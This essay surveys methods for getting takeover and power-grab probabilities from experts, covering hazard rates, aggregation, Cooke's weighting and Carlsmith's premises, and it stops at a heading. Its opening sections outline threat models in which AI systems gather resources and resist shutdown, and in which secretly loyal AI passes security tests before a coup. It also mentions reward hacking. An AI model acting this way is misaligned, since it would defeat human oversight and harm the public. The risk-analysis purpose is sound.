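# Expert surveys as a source of probabilities for models of AI takeover and power grabs

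## What takeover and power-grab models need from experts

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over human affairs against human wishes, and people cannot regain it. In an AI-enabled power grab, a person or small group uses AI to seize power illegitimately, for example in a coup. Economists, forecasters and AI safety researchers build mathematical models of such events, often to compare policies, for example by estimating how much a pause in AI development would reduce the risk or how much a government should spend on safety research. These models need probabilities as inputs, but neither event has happened, so there are no past cases to estimate them from. Modellers therefore use surveys of experts or expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities from experts where data are missing.

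Experts usually answer with cumulative probabilities, meaning the chance that an event will have happened by a given date, such as "5 percent by 2050".

### The two events

The philosopher Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, describes takeover as AI systems actively seizing power and thereby disempowering humanity. In rough outline, the worrying scenario is that companies and armies hand AI systems more and more work, until the systems outnumber people, outperform them in most fields and run much of the economy and the armed forces. Some of the systems pursue goals of their own. Money, computers and weapons help with nearly any goal, so the systems gather them and cooperate with one another, and at some point the people who want to switch them off can't. Bales doubts that AI will seek power so insatiably, but thinks the possibility is serious enough to ask what would follow.

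Bales distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment: domination, where AI systems illegitimately control what people do; incapacitation, where people can no longer build decent lives for themselves; and disenfranchisement, where humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation. People could live comfortably and still be disenfranchised. Extinction is a separate outcome, so a forecast of human extinction from AI can't be used as a forecast of takeover. It isn't even a reliable lower bound, since people might use AI to make a weapon that kills everyone without any AI system taking control first.

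*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, gives an example of a power grab that starts inside an AI company. The chief executive replaces most of the staff with obedient AI systems and orders them to build a next generation that is secretly loyal to the executive. That generation designs its successors the same way. Eventually the army buys robots that run on the compromised systems, and the robots pass their security tests and later carry out a coup. A head of state could instead openly insist that robot soldiers put presidential orders above the law. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that both routes depend on AI far more capable than the AI of the time.

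A second piece, Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, compares how bad the two events would be, which only makes sense if they are separate. They can still happen one after the other. A plotter might seize power with AI systems that only pretend to be loyal, then lose it to them. A model that adds the two probabilities counts that sequence twice.

Authors also draw the line round "takeover" in different places. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, count a takeover whenever AI makes the most important decisions and humans cannot interfere, even if people gave up control willingly and the AI serves them well. Their model has four inputs: p₁, the chance that AI able to do all economically valuable work better than people arrives within some period; p₂, the chance of takeover if it does; p₃, the chance that the AI's goals then conflict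 with human flourishing; and p₄, the chance that an AI with good goals at the start fails to correct them when they later go wrong. The probability of doom, meaning extinction or permanent disempowerment, is

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If all four probabilities are one half, the chance of takeover is 25 percent and the chance of doom is 19 percent. If they are 1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, another of their examples, the chance of takeover is 80 percent and the chance of doom is 15 percent. Two experts can therefore give similar probabilities of doom while disagreeing greatly about takeover, so a modeller has to know which of the two an expert was estimating.

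### Why nobody can count them

Forecasters can estimate the chance of an ordinary coup by counting past coups, much as an insurer counts house fires. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 1,161 coup events between 1945 and early 2026: 472 realized coups, 408 attempts and 281 conspiracies. Realized coups therefore averaged nearly six a year worldwide.

But the count covers the wrong events. The political scientists Powell and Thyne, who keep another large dataset, count only open, illegal attempts by soldiers or other "elites within the state apparatus" to remove the sitting executive. That excludes the head of an AI company, who is outside the state apparatus, and a president who uses loyal AI systems to escape the limits of the office, who is already the sitting executive. Even where the definition fits, plotters have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. Forethought's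 central worry is that advanced AI would remove that need, so the rarity of coups in established democracies is less reassuring than it looks.

The closest substitute for a historical count of AI takeovers is a set of analogies. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected reference classes, groups of past events that the arrival of superhuman AI might resemble, and worked out how often things went badly in each. One class is the appearance of a much more intelligent species, such as humans, where the highest extinction figure is 67 percent of species. Another is known threats to human survival, such as asteroids and supernovae, where the highest figure is 0.056 percent. Depending on how one interprets and combines the classes, the estimated chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

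Critics of the method call this "reference-class tennis" because each side answers the other with its preferred comparison. Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which one a person must accept to get a high or low estimate. That seems fair, but the top of the range is still more than 1,600 times the bottom, and no sensible modeller would trust a calculation based on it.

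According to *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, models in this field rely on subjective assessments of their uncertain variables. Growiec and Prettner see no historical precedents or close analogies, and they knew of no expert estimates for their model's four inputs. They therefore used rough guesses that reproduce the overall figures some well-known people have given in public.

### Anchor points and hazard rates

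An anchor point is a cumulative probability at a stated date that the model must match. If the experts' estimate is 5 percent by 2050, the modeller adjusts the model until its curve passes through that point.

Modelers usually adjust the hazard rate, which is the chance per year that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses a monthly hazard rate to model an irreversible loss of human control. A hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, but the probability of catastrophe within the year is about 11 percent, because each month's risk applies only if catastrophe has not already happened.

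The formula behind this is short. Let h be a constant hazard rate and t the number of years. Cut the period into many tiny steps; the chance of getting through all of them shrinks towards e^(−ht), and the cumulative probability is whatever is left:

F(t) = 1 − e^(−ht), or, turned round, h = −ln(1 − F)/t.

If a hypothetical expert gives a 5 percent probability for the 24 years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2050, then h = 0.0513/24, or about 0.21 percent a year. That rate also determines the model's probability for every other date. It implies 0.9 percent by the end of 2030 and 15 percent by the end of 2100, though the expert gave neither estimate.

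This is why a model needs probabilities for several dates. Suppose two experts both give 5 percent by 2050, but for 2100 the first gives 8 percent and the second 30. The first thinks the danger comes early and mostly passes, with the hazard averaging 0.06 percent a year between 2050 and 2100, less than a third of what it was before. The second expects the hazard to nearly triple, to 0.61 percent a year. A survey that asked only about 2050 would not distinguish them, and a model that held the hazard constant would give both 15 percent by 2100.

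When the hazard changes over time, the product ht gives way to the cumulative hazard H(t), the sum of the hazard over all the moments up to t:

F(t) = 1 − e^(−H(t)).

A single anchor point fixes the size of H at one moment but not how H accumulated up to then. For example, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the period from the first AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which lasts 18 months at full speed. Gan took the level of danger for that period, 75 percent, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and scaled the hazard to match, which gives a cumulative hazard of ln 4, about 1.39. The 75 percent figure does not determine when in those 18 months the danger falls, so Gan assumed that three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months or so. This makes the average monthly hazard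 there about fifteen times as high as before. The assumption matters because how much risk a pause avoids depends partly on when it comes. Gan discloses these choices, calls the inputs illustrative, and also reports results for 25 percent.

Gan counts time from a milestone in AI progress, whereas survey questions usually name a calendar year. A forecast for "by 2050" combines a belief about when very capable AI will arrive with a belief about how dangerous it will be once it has. A conditional forecast, a probability given on the assumption that something else is true, can separate the two. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gave probabilities for 2030, 2050 and 2100 under both slow and rapid AI progress. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research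 organisation RAND, want more conditional questions because an official can learn little from a bare 20 percent about whether a given policy would change that probability.

A constant hazard above zero, however small, also implies that the event is certain in the long run, which many experts don't believe. They may think there is one dangerous period, and that the risk nearly disappears if humanity gets through it. Growiec and Prettner's formula for human survival after a takeover allows for this by letting the hazard vary with time. If the hazard falls fast enough, the cumulative hazard stays finite and the chance of surviving forever stays above zero.

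### Two ways of asking about time

A survey can ask how likely an event is by a given year, such as 2050, or ask by what year the event reaches a given probability, such as 10 percent. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains how AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, uses both methods. It gives half of the respondents three specific years and asks for probabilities, and it gives the other half probabilities of 10, 50 and 90 percent and asks for years.

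People answer the two questions differently, although in principle both trace the same curve of probability against year. This is a framing effect, in which the wording or format changes the answer even though the event is the same.

The two formats are also awkward to combine. One person may give probabilities for 2033, 2043 and 2073, while another gives the years by which the probability reaches 10, 50 and 90 percent, so their answers may have no point in common. An analyst has to fit a full curve to each person's three answers before comparing them. Earlier analyses of the AI Impacts surveys used a gamma distribution, a standard curve with two adjustable numbers, which in general cannot pass through three given points. Adamczewski found one respondent who gave an event a 90 percent chance of happening within 150 years, but whose fitted curve gave it 99.98 percent. Such errors mostly cancelled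 out in the combined result, but they remain a problem for a modeller who wants to use one person's answers.

Asking experts for the year by which an event reaches a fixed probability works less well for takeover than for technical progress. Most people who expect a machine to do some job one day can name a year by which they are 50 percent sure it will. Someone who puts the total chance of AI takeover at 8 percent can only answer "never", which a curve-fitting program can't use. Asking for the probability of takeover by fixed years avoids this problem and provides anchor points directly.

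Whatever the format, a number that respondents have already seen can pull their answers towards it. This is anchoring bias, which is different from an "anchor point", an answer that a modeller chooses to use in a model after the expert has given it. Respondents who are first asked whether the risk is above or below 30 percent will probably give higher figures of their own than if the question had mentioned 1 percent. A modeller who then uses the inflated answer as an anchor point builds the bias into the model. Freitas-Groff sees a use for this pull, and recommends reference classes partly because people tend to start from a number and adjust, so they would do better to start from a reasonable one.

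### Many answers, one number

A survey produces hundreds of answers, but a model usually takes only one number as input, so the answers have to be combined. The method used to combine them can change the result more than people expect. Suppose five experts put the chance of takeover by 2100 at 0.1, 1, 5, 10 and 50 percent. The median is 5 percent, but the mean is about 13 percent.

A third method takes the geometric mean of the experts' odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. The method multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back into a probability, here about 3.5 percent. The table shows how each summary changes when one expert takes a more extreme view.

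| Five answers (percent) | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 1, 5, 10, 50 | 5 | 13.2 | 3.5 |
| 0.001, 1, 5, 10, 50 | 5 | 13.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.1, 1, 5, 10, 99 | 5 | 23.0 | 8.2 |

The median of the five experts' answers doesn't show that any of them is alarmed, and it would stay the same if the highest answer rose from 50 to 99 percent. The mean depends too heavily on that answer, which contributes 10 of its 13 percentage points and pulls it above the other four answers. The mean also barely changes if the lowest answer falls from one in a thousand to one in a hundred thousand. Adamczewski illustrates this with two answers. When they change from 1 and 10 percent to 0.1 and 10 percent, the mean falls only from 5.5 to about 5 percent, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2 to 1.0 percent.

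Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds because of that sensitivity. This makes sense if the person who answered 0.001 percent really knows something, but much less if that person was overconfident. A single answer of zero also makes the whole result zero. Analysts can first replace extreme answers with milder ones (winsorising), but the result then depends heavily on the replacement values. If the lowest of the five experts had answered 0, raising that answer to 0.1 percent would give a result of 3.5 percent, while raising it to 0.001 percent would give 1.4 percent. For this reason, Adamczewski rejects winsorising for headline results.

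Analysts can also average the years that people name for a given probability. The mean doesn't work here, because one respondent who writes "a million years" outweighs everyone else. The median avoids this problem, and it gives the same result whether analysts take it over years or over probabilities. Suppose the median probability for 2060 is 20 percent. Respondents who gave more than that reach 20 percent before 2060, and those who gave less reach it afterwards, so the median year for 20 percent is 2060. Adamczewski chose the median because this consistency is convenient, and reports very low confidence that it is better than the mean.

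If a modeller thinks each of the five experts is equally likely to be right, the chance of takeover is the mean, 13 percent, and a calculation of expected harm should use that. The median better describes a typical respondent. Neither number shows how much the experts disagree, so the modeller should also run the model with 1 percent and again with 50 percent to see whether the disagreement changes the conclusion.

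### Calibration, and the trouble with 2100

Calibration is the match between the probabilities a forecaster gives to events and how often those events happen. If a forecaster gives 10 percent to each of several hundred events and about a tenth of them occur, the forecaster is well calibrated at 10 percent. Weather forecasters can check their calibration this way every day.

Nobody can check takeover forecasts against a record of resolved cases. Sarma and colleagues note that even forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, a less exotic subject, lack such a record. A forecast for 2100 will resolve after most of the people who made it have died, and long after governments have made the decisions it could have informed. Waiting would not settle much either. If one forecaster gives takeover a 1 percent chance, another gives it 20 percent, and the century ends without one, the evidence favours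 the first by a ratio of only about 1.2 to 1 (99 percent to 80 percent). Forecasts for 2030 resolve soon enough to be useful, but the probabilities are small, and if nothing has happened by then, forecasts of 0.1 percent and 1 percent will look almost equally good.

Ranking forecasters by accuracy encourages honest forecasts on ordinary questions, but it encourages them to understate the risk of human extinction. Growiec and Prettner relay a warning of this kind about Metaculus, an online platform that ranks its users by accuracy. Users can safely predict that humanity will survive, because lost points won't matter to them if it doesn't.

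Sarma and colleagues conclude that planners should use such forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, rather than optimise around a point estimate. A modeller can partly follow that advice by running a range of inputs, but must still choose a number for each run and needs some reason to prefer one expert's number to another's. One possible reason is the expert's record on other questions. In Cooke's method, for instance, experts first answer test questions whose answers the organisers can check, and those who do well get more weight.

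## Cooke's method of weighting experts by test questions

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, set out this method in the 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. It is usually called the classical model because it treats each expert as a hypothesis and tests that hypothesis using classical statistics. Analysts have used it to estimate how radioactive material would spread after a nuclear accident, what a volcano might do next and how much ice will melt. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) reviewed 45 panels, in which 521 experts gave more than 67,000 probability distributions.

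The method suits quantities that nobody can measure directly but that resemble things people have measured. For example, researchers won't give people harmful doses of a new chemical to measure its toxicity, but an analyst can test toxicologists on existing measurements from other species.

### From test questions to weights

Each expert answers the real questions, whose true answers nobody knows yet, and a set of test questions from the same field. The experts don't know the answers to the test questions, but the analyst does or soon will. For every question, an expert gives three numbers. The expert thinks the true value has a 5 percent chance of falling below the first (the 5th percentile), a 50 percent chance of falling below the second and a 95 percent chance of falling below the third.

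These numbers cut the scale into four intervals with probabilities of 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent. If the expert has judged the uncertainty correctly, the true values will fall into the four intervals in roughly those proportions. The calibration score measures how well they do. Let N be the number of test questions, pᵢ the probability of interval i, and sᵢ the share of true values that actually fell there. The analyst calculates

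T = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ),

where an empty interval adds nothing. T is zero if the shares match the probabilities exactly, and it grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the chance that an expert whose percentiles were exactly right would get a T at least this large through bad luck. The analyst reads it off a standard curve, the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

An expert who answers ten test questions might have 1, 4, 4 and 1 true values in the four intervals. Each outer interval then contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05), or 0.069, and each inner one contributes 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45), or −0.047. The four terms add up to 0.044. T is 20 times that, or 0.89, which gives a calibration score of 0.83. The table compares this with some other patterns.

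| True values in the four intervals | T | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |
| 0, 2, 3, 5 | 17.3 | 0.0006 |

With ten questions, the highest possible score is 0.83, because a perfect match would require fractional numbers of true values in the intervals. The expert with counts of 3, 2, 2, 3 is badly overconfident, because six true values fell outside ranges that should have held about nine of the ten. The expert with counts of 0, 2, 3, 5 guessed too low.

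Calibration alone would reward experts for giving very wide ranges, so the method also scores how informative their ranges are. For each question, the analyst chooses a scale that covers every expert's answers and the true value, then measures how far the expert's distribution departs from an even spread over that scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert whose 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles are 5, 50 and 95 scores zero, while one whose percentiles are 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.15. The expert's information score is the average over all the questions.

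An expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores. Calibration mostly determines the weight, because information scores usually differ by a factor of about three within a panel, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude. If the overconfident expert with 3, 2, 2, 3 had three times the information score of the expert with 1, 4, 4, 1, the better-calibrated expert would still get about 150 times the weight.

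The analyst also sets a cut-off and gives no weight to anyone whose calibration score falls below it. The combined forecast is the weighted average of the remaining experts' distributions, and the analyst usually chooses the cut-off that makes this forecast score best on the test questions. With a cut-off, experts can maximise their expected weight in the long run only by giving the percentiles they really believe.

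Cooke's method often leaves very few experts with any weight. In 15 of the 45 panels that Cooke and Goossens reviewed, one expert got all the weight. One of those 15 was a panel of eleven experts on the Montserrat volcano, who answered eight test questions.

### Ice sheets in 2100

For *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues brought 22 specialists to two-day workshops near London and in Washington. The experts answered 16 test questions, then estimated how much snow, meltwater and ice the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets would gain or lose by 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. They gave separate estimates for warming that levels off at 2 °C and at 5 °C. A takeover modeller would also want estimates for several dates, conditional on a stated scenario.

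The experts' calibration scores spanned seven orders of magnitude. The analysts gave weight only to the eight experts who scored above 0.01, six from the American workshop and two from the European one. For 2 °C of warming, the weighted forecast of the ice sheets' contribution to sea level by 2100 had a median of 26 centimetres and a 95th percentile of 81 centimetres. For 5 °C, the median was 51 centimetres and the 95th percentile was 178 centimetres. Adding the other causes of sea-level rise, such as the expansion of warming water, raised the 95th percentile for 5 °C above two metres.

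Bamber and colleagues chose a cut-off of 0.01 because they wanted both workshops represented. The best-scoring cut-off, 0.399, would have left only two experts. The looser cut-off lowered the combined score on the test questions only slightly, from 0.49 to 0.48, and made the final ranges somewhat wider.

Weighting experts tends to change the width of a forecast's range more than its median. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe a panel on invasive species in the Great Lakes in which seven of nine experts got no weight. The medians were similar to those from equal weighting, but equal weighting made the 90 percent ranges about a third wider on average.

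### Whether the weights help on new questions

Experts differ in how well they do on the test questions. Colson and Cooke examined 320 experts from 33 panels run between 2006 and 2015. Only 87 had a calibration score above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001, even though they were established specialists answering questions about their own fields. Researchers disagree about whether experts who do well on the test questions also do better on the real ones.

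The early evidence couldn't settle this. Performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of the 45 older panels, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the comparison favoured them in two ways. Cooke and Goossens judged the forecasts by the product of calibration and information, which is also the formula for the weights, and they used the same questions that had set the weights.

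Cross-validation avoids the second problem. The analyst sets the weights using some of the test questions and checks the combined forecast on the others. Robert Clemen, an early critic, held back one question at a time in 14 panels and found that performance weights beat equal weights in nine, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng later tried this on 40 panels and found no significant difference.

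Cooke replied, convincingly, that holding back one question at a time is biased. The procedure always shifts weight towards whoever did worst on the question held back. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80 percent chance of heads, another gives it 20 percent, and it lands heads five times in ten. The experts have done equally well, so a simple weighting by past success gives them equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50 percent. If one of the tails is held back, the other nine tosses include five heads and four tails, so the expert who favoured heads gets four times the weight of the other, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail only a 32 percent chance. Likewise, if a head is held back, the combined forecast gives it only a 32 percent chance.

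Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, set the weights using 80 percent of the test questions and checked them on the other 20 percent, for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 newer panels. If the two were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would occur about once in a thousand times. The performance-weighted forecasts did better because they were twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, although their average calibration score was only about three quarters as high.

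So the gain comes from narrower ranges that are slightly less reliable. That tradeoff may suit someone who needs a central estimate of fish stocks, but a takeover model depends on the tails, where overly narrow ranges do the most harm.

Cooke's co-authorship is a reason for some caution, and the comparison still uses the method's own measure, the product of scores. The weights also did better on a simpler measure in an earlier cross-validation by Eggstaff and colleagues, which Colson and Cooke cite. The true value was closer to the performance-weighted median than to the equal-weighted one in 74 percent of 75 million predictions. However, *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites several studies in which equal weights did about as well or only slightly worse, and equal weights need no test questions.

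Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, found a different flaw in the calibration formula, which assumes that the test questions are independent. Analysts often ask about the same quantity in several regions or years, so one surprise can push many true values into the same interval and give a well-calibrated expert a low score for being wrong about one thing. In simulations with strongly related questions, up to 68 percent of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05, when only 5 percent should have. However, correcting the scores did not improve the combined forecasts, because the uncorrected formula still gave less weight to the worst experts.

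### What would test a takeover forecaster?

Cooke and Goossens think test questions are useful only if people accept that doing well on them is relevant to the real questions. General-knowledge questions are unsuitable because specialists are no better than anyone else at guessing, say, the population of Venice, and their guesses don't predict how well they will do in their own field. Where analysts can't find relevant test questions, Cooke and Goossens advise them to give up on performance weights and aim for something else, such as a census of what experts believe, which is what an ordinary survey of AI researchers is.

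Analysts can easily write questions about AI that will have answers within a year, such as the best score on a given benchmark or the number of serious incidents that companies report. But predicting benchmark scores well shows an understanding of technical progress, while takeover also depends on what goals AI systems turn out to have and on whether companies and governments notice in time. An analyst could test experts on power grabs with questions about past coups, but AI-enabled coups might not need soldiers' cooperation. Colson and Cooke also cite a warning from Granger Morgan, who studies expert elicitation, that there may be no predictive expertise about outcomes that depend heavily on behaviour.

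Calleo's reanalysis of a panel on political violence gives some idea of how such a test might go. The experts answered 21 test questions about terrorist attacks, insurgencies and wars in eight regions. All 15 who answered every question had calibration scores below 0.001. One of them still got 98 percent of the weight, despite being too poorly calibrated for a modeller to put much trust in their numbers. Calleo estimated that the questions held only as much information as about 11 independent ones, but the panel was still poorly calibrated after allowing for this.

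Questions about AI progress would probably have the same weakness, because most of the answers depend on how fast the whole field moves. If progress is faster than everyone expected, many true values will fall above the experts' 95th percentiles, much like the 0, 2, 3, 5 pattern. The best scores would then go to whoever happened to expect the fastest progress in that one year.

The format is also a problem, because experts in all 45 of the older panels gave percentiles for a quantity such as a temperature or a cost, while takeover either happens or doesn't. Asking for percentiles of the year of takeover wouldn't help with experts whose answer is "never". Cooke's method has a version for yes-or-no events, in which experts sort events into bins labelled 10 percent, 20 percent and so on, but those bins are far too coarse for this purpose. To tell whether the events an expert rates at 1 percent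 happen 1 percent of the time rather than 0.1 percent, an analyst would need several hundred such events.

The method fits some of the inputs to a takeover model better, such as how much computing power the largest AI company will have in 2030. Experts can give percentiles for that quantity, and analysts could write clearly relevant test questions about chip sales and data centres.

### The IDEA protocol in studies of AI risk

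Several recent studies of AI risk have used a related procedure, the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), a variant of the Delphi method of questioning experts in rounds. As *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes it, each expert first studies the risk model alone and gives estimates with written reasons. The group then discusses the points on which the estimates differ most, each expert gives a revised estimate, and the organisers combine the revised estimates mathematically. The procedure does not include testing the experts on questions with known answers.

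The discussion does not have to end in agreement. It is partly meant to clear up ambiguous wording, which would matter a great deal for a word like "takeover".

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) applied the protocol to one step of a cyberattack. The organisers showed cybersecurity experts the hardest task that a hypothetical language model could solve on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, and asked for the probability that a criminal group with that model would successfully develop and deploy malware. Because the forecasts are conditional on a Cybench result, a modeller can update the risk whenever a new AI system is tested.

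*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) extended this to whole attacks. For each question, experts gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay between the two extremes. Letting experts state their own confidence is meant to reduce overconfidence. One model of ransomware attacks on smaller firms had ten risk factors at five levels of AI ability, so each expert faced 50 sets of estimates. To shorten the list, the organisers left out factors that already had a probability of at least 85 percent.

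*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports on a workshop whose participants doubted that formal elicitation would carry over well to AI risk. They thought that there were too few experts, that hardly anyone knew both AI development and the area at risk, and that the procedures cost too much.

Language models would cost less than human experts, and some researchers have begun to weight models' answers by Cooke's method. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) found that the weights helped most when a panel included unreliable models, while a simple majority vote was competitive when all the models were strong. Models could answer thousands of test questions in an afternoon, but researchers would still have to find questions relevant to takeover.

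## Carlsmith's six premises and the people who scored them

Nobody can test experts on past AI takeovers, but a modeller can split a takeover into steps and ask experts about each one. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) splits it into six. Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk, wrote the report mainly to set out an argument. It also works as a small mathematical model whose inputs are all personal judgements. At least 33 other people have since given their own inputs.

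### Six premises and their product

All the premises concern the period up to 2070, a date that Carlsmith chose because many readers could expect to live to see it. In short form, with Carlsmith's probabilities, they are:

1. Timelines (65 percent): people become able, at a bearable cost, to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion. The systems also make plans and understand what power over humans would do for those plans.
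2. Incentives (80 percent): there are strong incentives to build such systems.
3. Alignment difficulty (40 percent): it is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use.
4. High-impact failures (65 percent): some systems in use do seek power this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total.
5. Disempowerment (40 percent): the power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
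6. Catastrophe (95 percent): this loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation.

Each probability after the first assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The chance that all six are true is therefore their product:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5 percent.

The first five premises together describe an AI takeover, and the product of their probabilities is 5.4 percent. The sixth is a judgement about how bad a takeover would be, so it doesn't belong in an estimate of the probability of takeover alone. Carlsmith also excluded cases in which AI gives power to the wrong people, so his estimate doesn't cover AI-enabled power grabs.

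Carlsmith argues for some of these numbers more than others. He based the 65 percent for timelines on other Open Philanthropy research and expert opinion, and he invites readers to substitute their own figure. The 40 percent for alignment difficulty is a compromise. He expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances, but perhaps not so hard to build one that avoids seeking power in the circumstances it actually meets, and he expected ordinary testing to catch many faults. He chose 40 percent for the disempowerment premise because $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, falls well short of the end of human control.

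The total is sensitive to the two premises Carlsmith put at 40 percent, alignment difficulty and disempowerment. Raising the first to 70 percent increases the total from 5.1 to 9.0 percent, and raising both to 70 percent increases it to 15.7 percent. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent. His central estimate also varied between 1 and 10 percent, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

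### Why Carlsmith raised the estimate

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report that put the total probability above 10 percent, without new figures for the premises. He explained the change in a 2023 essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk*. His earlier total of 5 percent, with 65 percent for the timelines premise, implied only about an 8 percent chance of catastrophe once the systems exist (0.051/0.65). When Carlsmith imagined facing machines that outdo people at science, strategy and persuasion, he realised he would be far more worried than an 8 percent risk would warrant.

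Modellers can run the same check on any expert who gives both an overall probability of catastrophe and a probability that the dangerous systems arrive. They divide the first by the second to get the implied probability of catastrophe if those systems arrive, then ask whether the expert believes it.

In the essay, Carlsmith also explains how much a consistent forecaster can expect to change their mind. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster expects to hold later. Someone at 5 percent should therefore think it at most 50 percent likely that they will ever reach 10 percent. Carlsmith passed 10 percent in about a year and wasn't sure the evidence in between justified it. He wrote that his first number may just have been wrong. That should worry anyone who uses a single expert's estimate as an anchor, since Carlsmith had thought about the question far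 longer than most survey respondents do.

### Twelve reviewers

Twelve reviewers, including philosophers, AI safety researchers and forecasters, commented on the report and gave their own probabilities. The table shows the ten who scored the premises in roughly Carlsmith's form. Not all of them calculated their overall probability by multiplying their premise probabilities.

| Percent | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Total |
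|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | none given | 2 |
| Anonymous | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
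| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

Of the other two, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares gave a total above 77 percent, and a second anonymous reviewer gave one below 0.001 percent. The highest total is almost four million times the lowest. If those two bounds count as exact answers, a modeller could defend summarising the twelve totals by their median (about 2.8 percent), their mean (about 17 percent) or their geometric mean of odds (about 1.3 percent).

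Two people can give the same total while disagreeing about the premises. Wallace and the first anonymous reviewer both give 2 percent, but for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace doubts that anyone will build such systems by 2070, but thinks serious failures are very likely if people do build unsafe ones. The anonymous reviewer expects the systems to arrive but trusts people to learn from early accidents. If the systems appeared tomorrow, Wallace's other answers would imply a risk of about 17 percent, while the anonymous reviewer's would imply only 2.5 percent.

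Lifland and Carlsmith give the same probability for timelines, and most of the sixfold gap between their totals comes from alignment difficulty and disempowerment. Thorstad's total is very small mainly because of two answers, one in a thousand for alignment difficulty and one in two hundred for disempowerment.

Splitting the argument into premises also makes evidence easier to use, because a finding may bear on only one of them. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, matched Carlsmith's premises to narrower claims and looked for evidence on several of them. Hadshar found plenty of evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified goals. For example, a program that earned points for hitting targets in a boat-racing game went in circles hitting them and never finished the race. But as of 2023, Hadshar knew of no public example of an AI system seeking power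 because its goals had gone wrong. A modeller with newer evidence could revise the third or fourth premise without changing the others.

These reviewers were not a random sample. Carlsmith writes that most of the people he discusses AI risk with already worry about it, which was a good reason to ask some outsiders. He says he tried to allow for this skew in his own numbers.

### The superforecasters

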